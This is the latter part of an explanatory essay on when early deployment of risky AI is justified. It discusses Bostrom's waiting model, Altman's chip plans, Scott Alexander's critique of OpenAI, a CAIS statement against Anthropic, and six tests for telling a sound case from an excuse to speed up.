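| 50% | 3.4% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years |

Waiting is pointless if progress is very slow, and a short wait is enough if it is very fast. Discounting future years by 3 percent lengthens the nine-year wait to about eleven years.

The choice of whose interests to count changes the answer much more. Suppose the AI risk starts at 50 percent and falls by 10 percent a year, while other catastrophes have a yearly risk of 0.1 percent. If the only aim is for humanity to survive, the launch should wait about 38 years, until the AI risk is below 1 percent. Bostrom's results favor launching earlier mostly because they count the people who would otherwise die of old age and disease. He accepts that progress against ageing without superintelligence could justify waiting as long as 50 years,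 but he doesn't estimate how likely that is.

Bostrom told forum readers not to fixate on the numbers. He had planned a second analysis of how to minimise existential risk, but set it aside and said he might never complete it. A reader on LessWrong complained that the paper's conclusion depends on an unusual set of assumptions, and that lines such as the comparison of superintelligence to risky surgery would keep most people from noticing them.

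Häggström objects that the model misjudges what even living people want. Many care about future generations, and he expects most would reject even a 1 percent chance of dying in an AI apocalypse in exchange for a thousand-year life. He thinks nobody should launch superintelligence without the consent of a solid majority of the world's population, and criticises Bostrom for not mentioning consent. This is a strong objection to basing policy on the model's results, but it doesn't show that the arithmetic is wrong.

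The paper also gives little support to the claim that a few actors should move before others can. Its calculations have one decision-maker and no rivals, so an early start cannot cause proliferation in the model. Bostrom discusses competition separately, and finds it relatively attractive for a front-runner to use up its lead on safety before launching, because the delay needs no new regulator and ends automatically when a competitor catches up. But he estimates that current leads are only a few months, far shorter than most of the waits in the table.

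### What can anyone measure?

In the small model, the result depends mostly on how *L* compares with *s* and *T*. The number of actors is the easiest quantity to find for closed models, because few companies can train one, but nobody can count the people running an open-weight model.

The yearly risks *a* and *b* are much harder to estimate. As with the flu laboratories, a clean record is weak evidence that the risk is low. If three developers worked for two years without a catastrophe, each could still have a yearly risk of up to 39 percent, at 95 percent confidence. Showing that the risk is below 0.1 percent would take about 3,000 developer-years without a catastrophe. Near misses, such as the 2026 tests that reached real companies' systems, provide more data, but nobody knows how many near misses to expect for each catastrophe.

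*T* depends on future defences, and *L* consists of catastrophes that don't happen, so researchers have to measure them indirectly. The share of Glasswing's reported flaws that maintainers have patched gives some indication of how quickly a head start improves defences, but a few unpatched flaws could account for most of the danger, and many of the patched ones may never have mattered.

Researchers can at least study *s* by comparing how far behind other developers were before and after a release. They still have to guess what would have happened without the release, which is why Christiano and his critic could disagree so widely about ChatGPT's effect.

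Developers also have some control over *s*, through security and their choice of who gets access. If a restricted release brings proliferation forward by three months, and the later period would have lasted eight years, safe pioneers need to remove only about 3 percent of the later risk. If building the capability sooner brings proliferation forward by four years, they need to remove a third. A rough estimate of *L* might be enough to justify the restricted release, but justifying building the capability sooner requires much better evidence than anyone has.

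## How can a sound case be told from an excuse to speed up?

Nobody can measure most of the factors in a decision to deploy early, so developers have to use their judgement, and a company that profits from speed may judge in its own favour. Critics have made this charge most clearly against Sam Altman, over his plans for computer chips.

### Altman's chip plans

In February 2023, Altman gave a smaller compute overhang as one reason to prefer short timelines. Less than a year later he was raising billions of dollars for a network of chip factories because he expected AI chips to stay scarce, according to *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman is fundraising for a network of AI chips* (Ludlow, Bass and colleagues, 2024). In February 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported that the project might cost $5 trillion to $7 trillion. Axios' *What Sam Altman's chimerical trillions say about AI hype* (2024) dismissed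 those figures as preposterous. *Sam Altman’s $7 trillion AI chip dream has him rounding on critics* (Daniel, 2024) reported that Altman told his critics they could "grind to help secure our collective future" or write Substack posts about why the effort would fail.

The journalist Garrison Lovely pointed out the conflict the day after the Journal's report, in Obsolete's *Sam Altman's Chip Ambitions Undercut OpenAI's Safety Strategy*. He doubted that Altman would raise anything like $7 trillion, but noted that even 1 percent of it would nearly double a year's spending on chipmaking equipment. More chips would give a new AI more compute to expand into, which Altman had wanted to avoid. Lovely later added, in the LessWrong comments on the article, that OpenAI had secured up to $1.5 trillion in compute deals during 2025.

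In the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares call the overhang argument Altman's "excuse" for rushing ahead, and they think his hardware plans showed it was hollow. They see it as an example of how AI executives will use whatever argument might justify racing.

One reasonable defence of Altman, made by commenters on LessWrong, is that only idle chips create an overhang. If every new chip goes straight into an AI cluster, developers learn something from each expansion and no unused compute builds up. The danger would arise if the world ignored AI for 20 years while the price of compute halved every two or three years. Chips that once cost $7 trillion would then cost about $27 billion, and somebody could make an enormous leap in AI capability.

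The other version concerns spending. Suppose a company builds AGI with $1 billion of chips and can raise $100 billion the following year. It can then increase its compute a hundredfold, even though no chips were idle when it began. If the industry is already spending near its limit, no company can make that jump. One commenter therefore thought a slow takeoff would include huge investment before AGI.

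A critic in the same discussion replied that the right comparison is between a world with Altman's factories and the same world without them. The world with the factories has more chips, which any better algorithm could use. The critic also pointed out that not everything that brings AGI closer can slow the takeoff. If a century of technical and economic progress happened overnight, takeoff would last a day. A slow takeoff requires something to hold AI back while everything else advances, and for Altman in 2023 that was apparently the supply of chips. Anyone relying on that limit to slow takeoff should expand the chip supply last.

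The defence also undermines Altman's argument that overhang is a reason to prefer short timelines. If chips in steady use don't create an overhang, then a slower schedule doesn't create one either, as long as companies keep using their chips.

Altman may have been sincere in 2023 and later changed his mind, as Lovely suggested, or decided that other goals mattered more. In a post quoted in The Algorithmic Bridge's *5 Reasons For Altman's Bold $7 Trillion Bet*, he wrote that the world needed more AI infrastructure than people were planning to build and called it "crucial to economic competitiveness", but didn't mention overhang. His concern about overhang supported moving fast in 2023, but it doesn't seem to have restrained him once it became a reason to build less.

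### Alexander's oil company

The blogger Scott Alexander doubted Altman's essay before the chip plans became public. In *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*, written for Astral Codex Ten in 2023, he imagined ExxonMobil promising to do everything environmentalists wanted once climate change became a real threat, while pumping oil as usual until then. He accepted that the comparison is imperfect, because AI may do little harm until it reaches some level of ability. But even harmless chatbots can use up the time left to prepare. Forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus had moved their date for superintelligence from 2043 to 2031, leaving alignment researchers eight years instead of twenty, although Alexander suspected the forecasters had overreacted.

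He also thought Altman's case for gradual release did not support OpenAI's pace. A developer that wanted society to adapt would release one model, then wait until people had adjusted and researchers had learned what they could before releasing the next. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, helped Microsoft launch a chatbot in February, and planned to announce GPT-4 within months.

Alexander then tried to make better arguments for OpenAI. Careful developers might save their lead until models were dangerous enough for researchers to learn something useful from them. Research now might use up the easy improvements in algorithms, so that a later AI could not exploit them all at once. Faster progress might also produce a frightening accident several years before a catastrophe, which would give governments time to respond.

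These arguments hold only if speeding up now gains time later, that later time is worth much more than time now, and companies and governments behave well when it comes. Alexander doubted all three. Rivals had matched OpenAI's language models within months, so he thought the research had moved everyone forward without creating a lasting lead. Alignment researchers told him that existing models already gave them as much work as they could handle.

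Events since then have partly tested the hope for an early warning. Alexander wrote that it would be much better for a frightening accident to come five years before dangerous superintelligence than five months before. The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 frightened people, but by September Amodei feared that more capable agents might do far worse within 6 to 12 months. If he was right, the warning came closer to five months ahead than five years.

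### When danger becomes a reason to hurry

*Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2014) describes a general form of this reasoning, which Bostrom borrowed from the nanotechnology researcher Eric Drexler. Häggström (2014) quotes it in *Superintelligence odds and ends III*. The argument concerns any very risky technology that people need a long time to prepare for. Its premises are that people will prepare only when they take the technology seriously, and that they will take it seriously only when a large effort to build it is under way. Its conclusion is that the effort should begin at once, because an early effort starts with worse tools and takes longer to finish, which gives people longer to prepare.

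The argument for starting early can work if people would begin preparing only once the effort is under way. Suppose an effort that begins now would take 20 years, while one that begins in ten years would take 12. The early effort would finish two years sooner, but people would have eight more years to prepare. This advantage disappears if a good forecast could persuade them to start preparing within two years, because they would then have 20 years even if the effort began later. Scientists who warned about mirror bacteria got serious attention without building any, and once people take a danger seriously, this argument no longer gives a reason to speed up.

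Bostrom observes that the argument turns a great risk into a reason to go ahead, when it looks like a reason to stop. Readers should be cautious about the argument because even evidence that the technology is more dangerous could not count against building it. A developer who argues this way should be able to say what evidence would change the decision.

Bostrom calls this kind of reasoning "second-guessing", because it recommends actions or messages for the reactions they will provoke. He suggests there may be a moral case for avoiding it. If everyone says what they think will have the best effect, nobody can find out what anyone believes. Häggström shares this worry, but he had joined research projects aimed at AGI while believing that slower progress was usually safer. He argued that the field needed more people who cared about controlling AI. Even a sincere person can favour a convenient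 argument without noticing, and Häggström admitted that he might be deluding himself.

### Does a profitable argument deserve extra scrutiny?

In its 2023 reply to Christiano, the company Conjecture argued that the case for advancing AI capabilities should be overwhelming. It said that investors, journals and customers all reward progress in capabilities, so people will find arguments for such progress faster than arguments against it. One group can also advance capabilities without anyone else's agreement. Conjecture compared advancing capabilities to theft, which might occasionally be necessary but which nobody should accept because of a merely plausible argument.

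An alignment researcher who had worked at DeepMind replied that hardly anyone had tried to persuade safety researchers to advance capabilities, and that the case for slowing down had received more attention. The researcher also disliked critics demanding a higher standard of proof without first showing that closing an overhang did more harm than good. A commenter who had joined OpenAI was more sympathetic to Conjecture, and said they had to resist the temptation to believe that AI was less dangerous than it seemed.

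A profit motive makes an argument for going early weaker evidence, but not worthless. Suppose a neutral expert would argue for going early 90 percent of the time when going early is right and 20 percent of the time when it is wrong. A listener who starts out undecided should become about 82 percent confident after hearing the expert's argument. A company that profits from speed might make the same argument just as often when going early is right, but 60 percent of the time when it is wrong. Hearing the argument from the company should raise the listener's confidence only to 60 percent.

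An argument can be sound even if the person making it has a motive to speed up, and who makes it matters much less once listeners can check the premises themselves. Though suspicious, Yudkowsky and Soares recommend judging executives' arguments on their merits, without giving them extra credit. The motive still matters for anything outsiders can't check, such as results from unreleased models or drawbacks the company chose not to mention.

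A better reason to expect more proof from people who want to speed up is that the lost time is an immediate result of their decision, while the benefit usually depends on several later events. If a plan needs three independent things to go right and each has a 70 percent chance, it will succeed only about a third of the time. This reasoning applies to charities as much as to companies, and it doesn't depend on proving bad faith.

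### The charge against Anthropic

On November 18, 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a San Francisco nonprofit, published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. Its signatories wrote that Anthropic warns self-improving AI could escape human control, "yet races to build it first". They called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accused it of using its reputation for safety to attract investors and staff. The signatories included Soares, the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker, but also Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement for building AI as fast as possible. More than 1,000 people had signed by November 24, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) in *AISN #86*.

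Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, summarises CAIS's main charges that Anthropic warned about self-improving AI but presented it to investors as an advantage, dropped its unilateral commitment to pause, and lobbied to weaken AI safety bills.

Amodei came closest to an answer in his speech at the stock exchange the next day. According to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026), he promised to take "as long as is necessary" to be confident that the company's systems were safe and under human control, and not to bend to business or political pressure. In September, after a departing researcher had accused the company of gambling with people's lives, a spokesperson had claimed "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry" (City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*).

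The signatories make a good case that Anthropic has strong incentives to go fast. NPR puts the employees' combined holdings at about $232 billion, and each of the seven founders has a stake worth more than $20 billion. An independent trust can appoint four of the seven directors, but the founders can dissolve it if they all agree and a majority of voting shareholders approves. Roberto Tallarita, a Harvard law professor, thinks the founders and employees could use this power to override the trust in a dispute over delaying a model.

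It is harder to show that the world would be safer if Anthropic stopped, because its rivals might build the same systems anyway. The statement does not settle this, and its signatories would probably disagree about it, since some want AI to go faster. The dropped commitment is more telling than the stock market listing, because the case for trusting a careful leader depends on that leader showing restraint. Amodei's new promise is broader than Anthropic's written policy, which commits the company to delay only in certain situations. But he did not say how confident the company must be or who would decide.

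### Six tests

A case for early deployment can be false even if its supporters are sincere, and people can use a true one as an excuse to speed up even though they won't do the harder things it requires. Outsiders can check for both problems by asking six questions.

1. Would the capability arrive soon anyway? If holding back would delay a danger by ten years, going early creates much of the danger it is supposed to manage. Evidence that rivals are close is weaker if they are hurrying because of the advocate. Four companies can each point to the other three and all be wrong that the race is unavoidable.

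2. Would going early hurry others? Faster proliferation can cancel the gains from learning, so the advocate should estimate how much sooner others will have the capability, and allow for copying, investment and leaks.

3. Could containment or a weaker version teach the same? Only the additional knowledge counts in favour of the more dangerous option. An advocate should be able to name the question that existing systems can't answer.

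4. Will the lessons reach the people who need them before the window closes? A discovery prevents nothing if it stays inside a company or if nobody has time to act on it. The slowest step matters most, whether that is writing a patch or persuading a government.

5. Did the advocate fix a stopping point in advance and keep to it? Most versions of the argument rely on restraint later, when stopping will be more expensive. OpenAI's Charter contains a promise to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that gets close to AGI first, for example if it has "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". Alexander welcomed this but asked who would judge the chance of success and which projects counted as safety-conscious. A useful stopping point needs a measurable condition and a judge outside the company.

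6. Does the advocate accept the argument's costly implications too? When an argument favours speed, a company that cares about safety and one that cares only about profit will both follow it. Outsiders can learn more when the same argument would cost the company money. Someone worried about overhang should be reluctant to build chips, and someone who wants few actors to hold a capability should spend heavily on security and keep the weights closed.

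Some of these questions matter more than others, so counting the favourable answers is not enough. If early deployment greatly speeds up everyone else, or if a safer method would teach the same lessons, the case fails however sincere its supporters are. If the only problems are with the stopping point and the burdensome implications, early deployment may still be right, but a regulator or another developer should control it.

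In the table, "yes" always favours the people who went ahead.

| | Atomic bomb, 1945 | Recombinant DNA | H5N1 | OpenAI, 2023 | Glasswing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coming soon anyway? | Yes | Yes | Unknown | Probably | Yes |
| Avoided hurrying others? | No | Yes | Not after publication | No | Mostly |
| Used the safest way to learn? | Disputed | Yes | Disputed | Partly | Partly |
| Lessons arrived in time? | No | Yes | Not clearly | Partly | Partly |
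| Stopping point set and kept? | No | Yes | No | No | Unclear |
| Accepted the costs? | Some did | Yes | Partly | No | Partly |

The first "yes" for the atomic bomb is less certain than it looks, because the bombing of Hiroshima itself sped up the Soviet bomb project. Whether a demonstration could have taught the same lesson depends on whether the aim was to start talks on international control or to create a lasting taboo against using nuclear weapons. Someone who thinks the taboo is the main reason these weapons haven't been used in war since 1945 could also argue that the lesson was learned in time.

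Recombinant DNA does best partly because its scientists did not go ahead early. Its stopping point is somewhat disputable. Researchers waited for the meeting as agreed, but NIH later relaxed its rules before the safety tests had settled the argument.

Whether the H5N1 experiments hurried others depends on the danger being considered. They could not make wild viruses evolve faster, but publishing the methods made it easier for other laboratories to repeat the experiments. Supporters who cared mainly about a natural pandemic therefore had a stronger case than those who also had to consider deliberate misuse.

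To dispute the claim that OpenAI hurried others, a defender could cite Christiano's guess that ChatGPT brought powerful AI forward by only a few weeks. A reader of *Planning for AGI and beyond* on LessWrong also noted that OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 described postponing the release to reduce acceleration. But Altman had expected short timelines to make coordination easier, and in November 2026 he described the rivalry between AI companies as a "race dynamic in the fog of war" and called it bad. That rivalry is a poor result for the strategy, though coordination might have been even worse on a slower schedule.

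Glasswing probably did little to hurry OpenAI, whose similar model appeared within three weeks, too soon to have been built in response. But its publicity may have encouraged other developers to invest in hacking ability. The stopping point is harder to judge. Anthropic added safeguards before the public release, as it had said it would, but outsiders had no agreed way to measure whether they were good enough. Anthropic also gave up some revenue by keeping the model off general sale for nine weeks, though it paid for very little of the work its discoveries created for maintainers.
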